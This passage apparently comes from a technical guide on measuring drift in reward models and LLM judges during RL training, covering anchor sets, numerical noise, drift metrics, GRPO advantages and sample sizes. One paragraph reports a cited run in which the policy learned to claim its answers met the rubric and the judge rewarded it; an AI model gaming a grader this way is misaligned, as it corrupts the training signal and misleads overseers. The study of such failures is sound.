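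Interconnects concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy figures of this kind. In the first three rows of the table, accuracy varied by about one percentage point whether the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 2.64, 0.82 or −0.16. This doesn't support Interconnects' suggestion that models with a wider average gap are less sensitive to such noise.

Before the fixes, increasing the batch size from 1 to 5 changed at least 45 of the 985 verdicts. The mean scores of the preferred and rejected responses each moved by less than 0.001, so someone checking only the means would have missed the changes.

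Correcting the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, had the opposite effect. At a batch size of 1, it raised the mean score of preferred responses from 2.68 to 3.61 and that of rejected ones from 2.77 to 3.77, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The rise was more than a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the shift that Zhang and Yang measured when Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5. A template error in the test script could therefore be mistaken for a change of judge.

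#### Precision, hardware and sampling

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the batch size can affect that order. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on mathematics and coding problems under 12 combinations of these settings. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so should produce the same text every time.

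With numbers stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, compared with zero for 32-bit numbers. In one example, "know" and "have" were almost equally probable as the next word, so a rounding difference changed which ranked first, and the rest of the output could then diverge. The accuracy of the two models that don't write long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems.

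An LLM judge that reasons before giving a score generates text in the same way as the models Yuan and colleagues tested, though none of those were graders. A reward model calculates its score without generating text, so rounding errors have less chance to grow. For the strong reward model in the table, the mean score of preferred responses stayed between 4.24 and 4.25 at all three batch sizes.

Yuan and colleagues recommend either greedy decoding at 32-bit precision or random sampling with several repeats. For anchors, it is usually better to keep the training run's settings and score each example several times, because changing the precision for the test slightly changes the grader.

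A team can't hold all of this constant when an outside provider hosts the judge. The provider processes requests from many users together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this batching as a main reason hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt. Driver and library updates can also change the results. Sometimes the provider restricts the sampling settings too. OpenAI's service rejected the settings Zhang and Yang had been using, so they dropped them for both GPT judges.

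A grader can also reach its output limit before it finishes. In an early test, this happened in 18 of 202 outputs from Zhang and Yang's older Qwen judge, and they raised the limit. A team should record such cases as missing scores, because they may be more common on the items that need the most reasoning.

If the software has to change during a run, the team can score the anchors with the same grader just before and just after the update. A difference in scores is a real change in the reward if the training run also uses the new software. If only the test script uses it, the difference is an error in the test.

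### What to store

The team needs the exact text of every prompt, response and rubric, the template, the scoring code, and either the grader's weights or the provider's full version name for the grader. It should also record the hardware, precision, batch size, sampling settings and random seeds. Zhang and Yang saved a hash of each prompt and configuration file. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents, and it changes if someone edits them.

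The judge's full written output is worth keeping alongside the score, because it can help show whether the judge's assessment changed or only the number. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the explanations that the old and new judges gave for the same proposal. Among scores that moved by at least one point, the two judges had made essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, but only 19% for Gemma. These percentages are rough, since nobody had checked the comparison model's classifications against human readers.

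### Keeping the anchors out of training

A reward model trained on the anchors could keep scoring them close to their labels even if its standards for other responses had changed. The same goes for an LLM judge whose prompt includes anchors as worked examples.

The anchors' prompts, as well as the exact items, should stay out of training for the policy, the grader and any rubric generator. If the prompts stayed in the training pool, the policy would keep answering them, and its answers, some nearly identical to the anchors, could end up in the next round of comparisons for the reward model.

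Developers can also fit a grader to the anchors by hand. Suppose a new judge scores the anchors too low, so the team tries ten versions of its prompt and keeps the one whose scores are closest to the originals. The anchors are no longer a fair test of that prompt, because the team used them to choose it. The Gemma conversion failed in this way when a line fitted to the anchors made the match worse on other proposals.

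The team should hold a second anchor set in reserve. It should score both sets with the starting grader, then leave the reserve set alone until it has chosen a correction or the run has ended. Each time the team uses the reserve results to choose between options, the reserve set becomes a less independent check.

### Another meaning of "anchor"

In benchmarks that rank language models, an "anchor" is usually one model whose answers the judge compares with every other model's. This requires fewer comparisons than judging every possible pair. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the anchor on a benchmark of 750 prompts and compared each resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairs.

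With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical order) ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the study. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Models in the middle of the ranking made the best opponents.

A set of middling responses would have missed the change in Gemma, which became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues doesn't imply that anchor items should be middling, because they wanted to rank models with a given judge, whereas re-scoring compares versions of the judge on fixed responses. Zhang and Yang cite the study when discussing the narrow range of their Gemma anchor scores, but it didn't test that problem.

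An anchor set needs some pairs of responses that are close in quality, because almost any grader will choose the better response when the gap is large.

The study applies more directly when the policy is rewarded for beating a fixed opponent's responses. As the policy improves, it may win so often that the reward no longer separates its better answers from its worse ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise choosing a stronger opponent as the models being compared improve. Replacing the opponent during training would change the reward for an identical response, so the opponent's responses are part of the grader and the team should store them too.

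### A design for ten checkpoints

Consider a run with ten checkpoints and a rubric of three criteria. The team chooses 40 prompts and three responses to each, making 120 anchor items with one response apiece:

- 48 ordinary responses from the starting policy, chosen to cover a range of quality
- 24 responses from late in an earlier run
- 24 borderline cases, eight for each criterion
- 24 known failures, eight for each criterion

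Scoring each criterion in a separate call takes 120 × 3 = 360 calls. The starting grader and the ten checkpoints make 11 rounds, or 3,960 calls in total. Three repeats of every score bring this to 11,880. The number is different if the judge marks all three criteria in one call, or if it compares pairs. (Three responses to a prompt form three pairs, so 40 prompts give 120 pairs, each scored in both orders.)

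| How the judge scores | Calls per round | 11 rounds | 11 rounds, three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, all criteria together | 120 | 1,320 | 3,960 |
| One response, one criterion | 360 | 3,960 | 11,880 |
| One pair in one order, one criterion | 720 | 7,920 | 23,760 |

Repeating the scoring only in the first round would take fewer calls. With one criterion per call, five repeats at the start and one scoring at each checkpoint take 1,800 + 3,600 = 5,400 calls. Scoring a reserve set of 40 items three times at the start and three times at the end adds 720 calls.

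A call to a strong judge costs $0.00156 by Li's figures, with about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output. At that price, the whole test's 11,880 calls cost about $19, though a judge that writes out its reasoning would cost more. A training step that scores eight responses to each of 64 prompts on three criteria takes 1,536 calls, so the test uses about as many calls as eight training steps.

The human labels will probably cost more than the calls. If two people judge all 160 items, including the reserve, on three criteria, they make 960 judgments, which would take 16 hours at a minute each.

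## How to measure a change in the grader's scores

Re-scoring gives a team two scores for every anchor, and the metric that Shan and Shao propose reduces them to one number per criterion:

Drift(cₖ, t) = 1 − corr(sₜ(cₖ, x, y), s₀(cₖ, x, y))

Here cₖ is a criterion, and s₀ and sₜ are the scores for that criterion on a fixed, varied set of responses at the start and at step t. The suggested correlation is Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of two sets of scores and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It equals 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are opposite, so drift can range from 0 to 2. A team would set its own alarm threshold as a drop from the correlation it measured at the start. Crossing that threshold would lead to a new rubric or a human audit.

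Shan and Shao did not test the metric when they published it, and as of early October 2026 there appears to be no published test of it in a training run. The closest test is in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which compares frozen and updated versions of a network that predicts how hard each criterion is to pass by correlating their predictions with actual pass rates as the policy changes. Because the responses are new at every step, the result depends on the policy as well as the network.

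A falling correlation is hard to interpret when the responses aren't fixed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps, and had pairs of reward models rank them. The reward models were frozen, but the average rank correlation between them fell during training because the policy moved to responses on which they disagreed more.

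### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose a grader first gives five anchors, A to E, the scores 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The table shows four ways a later version might score them.

| Later scores for A, B, C, D, E | Mean | Standard deviation | Spearman's ρ | Drift | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 (no change) | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 (all fall by 2) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
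| 3.7, 4.7, 5.2, 6.2, 7.2 (gaps halve) | 5.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 4, 2, 5, 9, 7 (two swaps) | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 of 10 |
| 2, 4, 5, 9, 9 (top two tie) | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 of 10, 1 tied |

If every score falls by 2, the grader has become much harsher, but drift measured by rank correlation is zero because the order hasn't changed. Researchers have found shifts in severity in LLM judges that mark essays, and this metric would miss any that preserved the order. If two pairs of responses swap scores, the mean and standard deviation don't change, so a team tracking only those would miss the change in order. If the two best responses become tied, the correlation hardly changes, even though the grader no longer distinguishes between them.

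The metric behaves differently on pass-or-fail criteria, where it can detect a change in severity but not its direction. If 20 of 40 anchors pass at first and a stricter grader then fails 10 of those 20, ρ drops to 0.58 and drift is 0.42. Drift is also 0.42 if a more lenient grader instead passes 10 of the 20 that had failed. If all 40 anchors pass at the start, the metric is undefined, because a correlation requires variation in both sets of scores.

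Several other measures fill these gaps:

- **Mean shift** is the average of sₜ − s₀ over the anchors. It gives the size and direction of a change in severity.
- **Change in spread** is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. A value of 0.5 means the gaps between scores have halved on average.
- **Pair reversals** are the share of anchor pairs that the two graders put in opposite orders. New ties need a separate count.
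- **Agreement with reference labels** shows whether the new scores are closer to human judgment than the old ones.
- **Shifts by criterion and score range** are the same measures for one criterion at a time, or separately for anchors that first scored low, middling and high.

Severity and order are harder to separate when a judge gives whole-number scores. Li's judge scores each quality from 0 to 4, so one step is 0.25 when the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under the stricter prompt, which instructed the judge to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when undecided, the mean for helpfulness fell by 0.15. Since no single score can fall by 0.15, some responses fell by at least a whole step while others stayed put. This creates ties between responses that used to differ and separates others that used to tie. A shift in the mean of whole-number scores is therefore a reason to count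 ties and reversals too.

#### Agreement with labels

Accuracy against reference labels can stay the same even when a grader becomes stricter or more lenient. Suppose human raters pass 50 anchors and fail 50. The old grader agrees with 40 of the passes and 40 of the fails, and the new one agrees with 48 of the passes and 32 of the fails. Accuracy is 80% both times, but the new grader wrongly passes 18 responses where the old one passed 10. Reporting the true positive rate and the true negative rate separately shows that the new grader is more lenient.

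*RewardVerse* reports several of these measures for a video grader before and after the grader was trained, using the same 240 labelled items both times. No policy was learning from the scores.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score minus mean label | +0.610 | +0.164 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.457 | 1.332 |
| Spearman correlation with labels | 0.222 | 0.458 |

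Since the labels are fixed, the first row implies the mean score fell by about 0.45. That fall alone could be good or bad. Compared with the labels, the untrained grader was too generous, and the trained one ranks items better, though a correlation of 0.458 is still modest. The bias shrank on only 10 of the 16 qualities judged, so the average improvement would be misleading for the other six. Each version also wrote its own rubrics, so these figures combine the effects of new rubrics and a new judge.

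Measuring score changes criterion by criterion requires each criterion to stay the same. *MetaRubric* (2026), a method that revises rubrics during training, revised 29.8% of criteria on one dataset, 45.2% on another and 60.6% on a third. For the revised criteria, a team needs to score the examples separately with the old and new wording, as with any rewritten rubric.

### Reward models have no fixed zero

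A mean shift is easiest to interpret for an LLM judge whose prompt defines the scale. It means much less for a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preference probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score from such a model has no probabilistic meaning.

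The constant can differ between prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding any amount C(x) to all the scores for prompt x leaves the reward model's fit to the preference data unchanged, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. Two reward models trained separately on identical data can therefore end up with different values of C(x). In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, each reward model starts with a randomly initialised prediction head, the part that produces the score, so its zero point is arbitrary. A reward model that continues from its predecessor's weights starts near the old zero point, but nothing in the loss keeps it there.

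This can make both the mean and the correlation metric misleading. Suppose the old reward model gives scores of 1 and 2 to the responses for one prompt, and 3 and 4 to those for another. The new model adds 4 to both scores for the first prompt, so they become 5 and 6, and doesn't change the scores for the second. Over all four anchors, ρ is −0.6, drift is 1.6, which is close to the maximum, and the mean has risen by 2. Yet the new model still scores the same response higher for each prompt, by the same margin as before.

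Offsets between kinds of prompt seem to occur in practice. In *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on preferences from 61 kinds of task and found that it scored code generation and question answering on noticeably different ranges.

A team can cancel C(x) by subtracting from each anchor's score either the average score for its prompt or the score of one reference response chosen for that prompt. The remaining numbers are comparable between versions. The second method also gives a usable mean shift, which is the change in how far other responses score above or below the reference. Another option is to change how the grader is trained. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero, because they wanted to take the median or minimum of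 several models' scores.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores, unlike the zero point, determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. If a gap of 0.5 doubles after retraining, the grader has become more confident, and that chance rises from 62% to 73%. With labelled anchor pairs, a team can check whether the confidence is justified by comparing these percentages with how often the higher-scoring response is the preferred one. Peng and colleagues made this comparison on held-out data and found their standard reward model overconfident in most cases.

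#### EPIC, a distance between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduces Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a measure of how much two reward functions differ that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. EPIC was designed for reinforcement learning in general, where an agent takes an action in state s and arrives in state s′. Two reward functions count as equivalent if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives the other, where Φ is any bounded function that assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a long sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so they can't change which actions are best.

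EPIC first removes the added terms by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised functions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Unlike Spearman's correlation, Pearson's reflects the relative size of gaps, but it ignores any constant shift or positive change of scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

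The formula is simpler for a language model that gives one response per prompt. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and no further state follows. The first term in the brackets is then zero, and the last is the same for every response. This leaves the response's score minus the average score for that prompt, and the team correlates these differences.

For the two-prompt example, this gives a distance of 0, as it should. If the five anchors A to E are all responses to one prompt, the distance is 0 when every score falls by 2 or when the gaps between scores halve, 0.14 when the top two tie, and 0.37 after the two swaps.

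Gleave and colleagues also prove that if the distance between two reward functions is small, a policy that optimises one can lose only a limited amount of reward under the other. The proof requires the comparison to cover the situations that the resulting policies produce, which a small anchor set seldom does. A large distance may still be harmless, and they note that no distance measure between reward functions could rule this out in every environment.

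Later papers found weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's random draws include cases unlike the learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate. With anchors, a team can largely avoid this by averaging over real responses to the prompt. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type meets the paper's stricter standard for a guarantee about lost reward. EPIC is still a sensible way to compare two reward models on anchors, but a small distance doesn't prove that training will turn out the same with both.

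### Which changes reach the policy

Many recent training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response i receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (d + ε)

Here rᵢ is the response's score, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the small constant ε prevents division by zero when all the scores are nearly equal. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

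Suppose a new grader turns every score r for this prompt into ar + b, where a is positive. The group's mean becomes am + b and its standard deviation becomes ad. The new advantage is

A′ᵢ = (arᵢ + b − am − b) / (ad + ε) = a(rᵢ − m) / (ad + ε)

The constant b cancels, and so does the scale a as long as ε is tiny compared with ad. Because GRPO handles each group separately, a and b can differ from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary C(x) in a reward model has no effect on the policy.

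Some methods do not divide by d. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives some questions more weight than others, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, uses rᵢ − m alone. Another method, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the result differs from rᵢ − m only by a fixed factor, which is 8/7 for eight responses. Under both methods, adding a constant to every score still has no effect, but changing the scale does. If a new grader halves every gap between scores, the reward's contribution to the gradient is halved, while any penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same size and so has relatively more influence.

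If A to E form one group, these are the advantages with the division included:

| Change in the grader | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.66 | 1.49 |
| All scores fall by 2 | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.66 | 1.49 |
| Gaps halve | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.66 | 1.49 |
| Two swaps | −0.58 | −1.41 | −0.17 | 1.49 | 0.66 |
| Top two tie | −1.36 | −0.65 | −0.29 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

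When all scores fall by 2, mean reward in the training log drops by 2, but the policy update stays the same. The two swaps don't affect mean reward, but the policy now learns to favour D over E. Of the measures so far, mean shift is therefore the most useful for interpreting the log, while reversals are the best guide to how training is affected.

#### When severity still matters

The cancellation requires the scores of all responses to a prompt to change in the same way, which often isn't possible. A grader that gives pass/fail verdicts, for example, can't add a constant to a mix of passes and fails. If four of eight responses pass, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each fail −1. If a more lenient grader passes two more, the six passes have an advantage of +0.58 each and the two remaining fails −1.73. The two borderline responses have gone from −1 to +0.58, so the policy now learns to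 produce more responses like them instead of fewer.

A scale with a maximum causes a similar problem. If a grader that scores from 0 to 1 becomes more lenient by 0.3, responses that scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all receive 1. As with the tied groups in RACE, the policy then learns nothing from these responses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which all eight responses received full rubric credit for 41.2% of prompts at step 600. The policy had increasingly learned to claim that its answers satisfied the rubric, and the judge could give such answers high marks. That judge hadn't necessarily changed, but a grader that becomes more lenient would also push more groups to the maximum.

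Changes of scale matter when the reward is a sum of several scores, as it usually is with a rubric. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the separate rewards can change which responses GRPO favors. Suppose response P scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for style, and response Q scores 0.5 for both. P's total is 1.1 and Q's is 1.0. If a new grader doubles all the style scores, P's total becomes 1.3 and Q's becomes 1.5, so Q now has the higher reward. The ranking on each criterion is the same as before, so Shan and Shao's metric is zero for both criteria and misses the reversal. Adding a constant to all the style scores would not have changed which response had the higher total.

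MO-GRPO avoids the problem by normalising each reward within the group before adding them up. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead normalises with means and standard deviations taken from the starting policy's responses and kept fixed during training, so the normalisation doesn't shift as the policy changes. But if one component of the grader later changes scale, the fixed statistics won't correct for it, and the change will carry through to the total. Teams using this method therefore have particular reason to track the spread of each component on anchors.

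Random variation in scoring also limits the cancellation. *AgentOmnia* (2026) includes repeatability in its tests of reward models, because different scores for the same input add noise to the advantages. If the gaps between a grader's scores halve but its random variation doesn't, dividing by the standard deviation restores the gaps but also magnifies the noise.

### Better agreement doesn't always train a better policy

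Agreement with labels seems the natural way to measure whether a change improves the grader. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this agreement predicts the result of training. They trained two small language models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. In one condition the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on held-out questions.

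They also collected a fixed set of responses from the training runs and compared the judges' verdicts on those responses with labels, much as in an anchor test.

| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which ratings trained the better policy | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Settings in which ratings agreed better with the labels | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but still produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties. Their tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group with identical rewards. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and in seven of them fewer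 groups had the same reward for every response. GRPO therefore had more reward differences to learn from, even if some were wrong.

The explanation is plausible, but ties can't fully account for the result, because ratings also reduced ties with the smaller judge and the resulting policies were mostly no better. Many of the differences between policies were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The labels came from a majority vote of three language models, one of which was also the final grader, so "accuracy" means agreement with other models, not people. The study also compared two answer formats for the same judge, whereas drift involves a change partway through a run.

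A second comparison in the same study showed a clearer effect on severity. When asked to mark all the criteria in one call, the smaller judge passed more of them, especially those in the first part and the middle of the rubric. True positives rose, true negatives fell, and all eight combinations had more groups with uniform rewards. Marking criteria together produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. A team that switched to single-call scoring halfway through a run to save money would change the grader's severity by an amount that depends on each criterion's position in the rubric.

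### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the training software does with the scores.

| Use of the scores | Change that matters | Measure on the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward in the log | Any change in the average | Mean shift, relative to a reference response for a reward model trained on pairs |
| GRPO with one score per response | Order, ties and relative gaps within a prompt | Reversals and ties within each prompt, or EPIC distance |
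| Dr. GRPO or RLOO | The same, and the size of the gaps | Change in spread as well |
| GRPO with several scores added together | The scale of each score compared with the others | Spread for each criterion, and reversals in the total |
| Keeping only responses above a cut-off | Scores near the cut-off | Share of anchors that cross it |
| Choosing the best of several responses | Which response comes first | Share of prompts whose top response changes |

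If training compares responses to the same prompt, the grader's scores should also be compared within each prompt. With three responses per prompt, as in the ten-checkpoint design, Spearman's ρ is a coarse summary because, without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. It is easier to interpret a count of the reversed and tied pairs within each prompt, added up over all prompts.

A team using GRPO can also run the anchor scores through the training code's advantage calculation, once with the old scores and once with the new. This accounts for criterion weights, length penalties, score limits and any normalisation. The share of anchors whose advantage changes sign shows how often training would encourage a response under one set of scores and discourage it under the other. The result depends on which responses share a prompt.

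It also helps to track ties among the policy's current responses, because anchors of varied quality may still get different scores after the current responses have all reached the maximum. *RARE* (2026) does this for each criterion in its original rubrics, recording when all eight responses in a group first receive full credit on it. More criteria reached that point as training went on, and the rise was steeper later in the run. These records show which criteria have stopped giving the policy anything to learn from, but not whether the grader or the policy changed.

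## How to tell drift from noise

An unchanged LLM judge can give the same response different scores, because it usually samples its output at random. A team that re-scores its fixed examples will therefore see some change in scores at every checkpoint, and needs a rule for how much change counts as drift.

The uncertainty has two sources. Repeat noise is the variation between scores when the same grader scores the same item again. Item sampling is the variation from using one set of anchors rather than another equally suitable set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the total variance is the sum of the two, and points out that running the same questions repeatedly reveals only repeat noise. So a smooth curve of anchor scores over ten checkpoints doesn't show that the scores of other responses would have moved by the same amount.

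To tell whether the grader changed at all, the team only has to rule out repeat noise, the variation in scores when the same grader scores the same response again. Nothing else can move an unchanged grader's scores on fixed examples. To estimate how far the grader shifted on similar responses in general, the team also has to allow for variation due to which examples it chose.

A reward model doesn't sample its score, so repeated scores of the same response can differ only through the numerical error described earlier, which can be zero. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that a language model produced identical answer scores when the same batch was run twice, but changing the batch size from eight to one moved the scores by a median of 0.25. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), switching from 32-bit numbers to BF16 changed 2 of 192 labels from a GPT-2 text classifier. If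 batches and precision are fixed, any difference between two versions of a reward model is a real change in the grader, and the only statistical question is how well the average shift would hold for other responses.

### How much judges vary between repeats

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, it chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. No policy was training on the verdicts. The table gives agreement between runs as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

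| Judge | Checking summaries | Comparing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of the judges reached 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may be more consistent.

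*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) measures noise in a setting closer to training, where a judge's scores guided repeated attempts to convert tables into structured text. The judge scored 312 outputs three times each, and all three scores matched in 68.6% of cases. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 2.6 points but reached 25. The noise had a larger effect on which attempts scored highest, and these were the same in all three rounds for only 16 of 39 tables.

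Other judges hardly vary. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 responses three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses and the other for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Low repeat noise makes drift easier to detect, but it isn't evidence that the scores are accurate. Because noise differs between judges, a team has to measure it for its own judge on its own anchors.

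The anchors matter because judges are less consistent when responses are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and compared the verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying ability, and on 25% when they all came from one model, as they do in a GRPO group. These rates include both repeat noise and any preference for the first or second position.

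#### Temperature and averaging

Much of the noise comes from the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 11 judges marking essays, attributes 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats to temperature, depending on the judge. Changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved each judge's mean score by less than 1% of the scale.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero to reduce noise can distort the shift the team wants to measure. Suppose a judge passes a borderline answer 55% of the time at the start of a run and 45% of the time later, so the expected score falls by 0.10. At temperature zero, the judge might always pass the answer at first and always fail it later, so the score would fall by 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives an example in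 which doing so triples the variance between items.

A majority vote also changes the grader. If a judge passes a response 60% of the time, a majority of three verdicts would pass it 65% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that majority votes improved accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, which is useful if training also uses majority votes. If training uses single verdicts, the team should average the repeats instead, because averaging reduces the noise without changing the expected score. For a judge that gives its verdict in one token without reasoning first, Miller recommends using the probability of that token, which eliminates the sampling noise.

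Averages over many items vary much less than single scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for public-sector uses of language models, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

To estimate repeat noise, a team should compute the variance of each item's scores across runs, then average those variances over the items. Measuring how much the run means vary is less precise, because five runs give only five means. In Wang's simulated example with 100 items and five runs, the variance of the estimate based on run means was about 500 times greater than that of the item-level estimate.

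### How many anchors the test needs

Subtracting each anchor's old score from its new one removes most of the variation between good and bad responses, which would otherwise swamp a small shift. Miller's formula for the number of independent items needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ₀²/K₀ + σₜ²/Kₜ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest average shift worth detecting, and ω² is the variance of the true shift between items. The old and new graders have repeat variances σ₀² and σₜ² and score each item K₀ and Kₜ times. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution: z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size Δ (80% power).

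Suppose that with one scoring per version, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the team wants to detect an average shift of 0.05. The middle bracket is 0.15² = 0.0225, so

n = 2.80² × 0.0225 / 0.0025 ≈ 71 anchors

Detecting a shift half as large, 0.025, would take four times as many anchors, about 283. With 20 anchors, as in the monitor from *LLM Judges as Raters*, the smallest shift the team could detect with the same power would be 0.094.

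Extra repeats reduce only part of the variance. Suppose the 0.0225 consists of 0.0125 from differences between items and 0.005 from repeat noise in each of the two graders.

| Scorings by old grader | Scorings by new grader | Anchors needed | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 71 | 142 |
| 5 | 1 | 59 | 354 |
| 5 | 5 | 46 | 460 |

Even with unlimited repeats, the test would need 40 anchors. Adding anchors takes fewer judge calls than adding repeats, but each new anchor needs human labels.

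The right standard error depends on whether the team wants to know about these anchors or about similar responses in general. Using the same figures, with 71 anchors scored once each, the standard error of the average difference is 0.018, or 0.012 if it includes only repeat noise. An observed shift of 0.03 is 2.5 times 0.012, which is good evidence that the grader changed on these anchors. It is only 1.7 times 0.018, so the average shift over similar responses might still be zero.

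A team can measure σ₀² before training by scoring the anchors several times. It can't measure ω² until it has a second version of the grader, so it has to start with an estimate from an earlier grader replacement.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. The ten-checkpoint design has 120 responses to 40 prompts, and a grader that becomes stricter on one response to a prompt will probably become stricter on the others. If the differences for responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 times as large as for independent items. The 120 responses then give only as much precision as 60 independent ones, fewer than the 71 needed. Miller gives a "clustered" standard error that corrects for this by adding the products of deviations within each group. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, it was three times the uncorrected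 value. Repeats of one item are not independent either, so the team should average them before calculating a standard error.

### Testing many checkpoints and criteria

A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single test, but testing three criteria at each of ten checkpoints means running 30 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm with an unchanged grader would be about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰).

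The tests are related because each compares a later scoring with the same first one. If the first scoring was a little high, every later checkpoint would seem slightly harsher. A false alarm is therefore likely to recur, so alarms at several checkpoints in a row are weaker evidence of drift than they appear. Scoring the examples extra times at the start reduces this problem.

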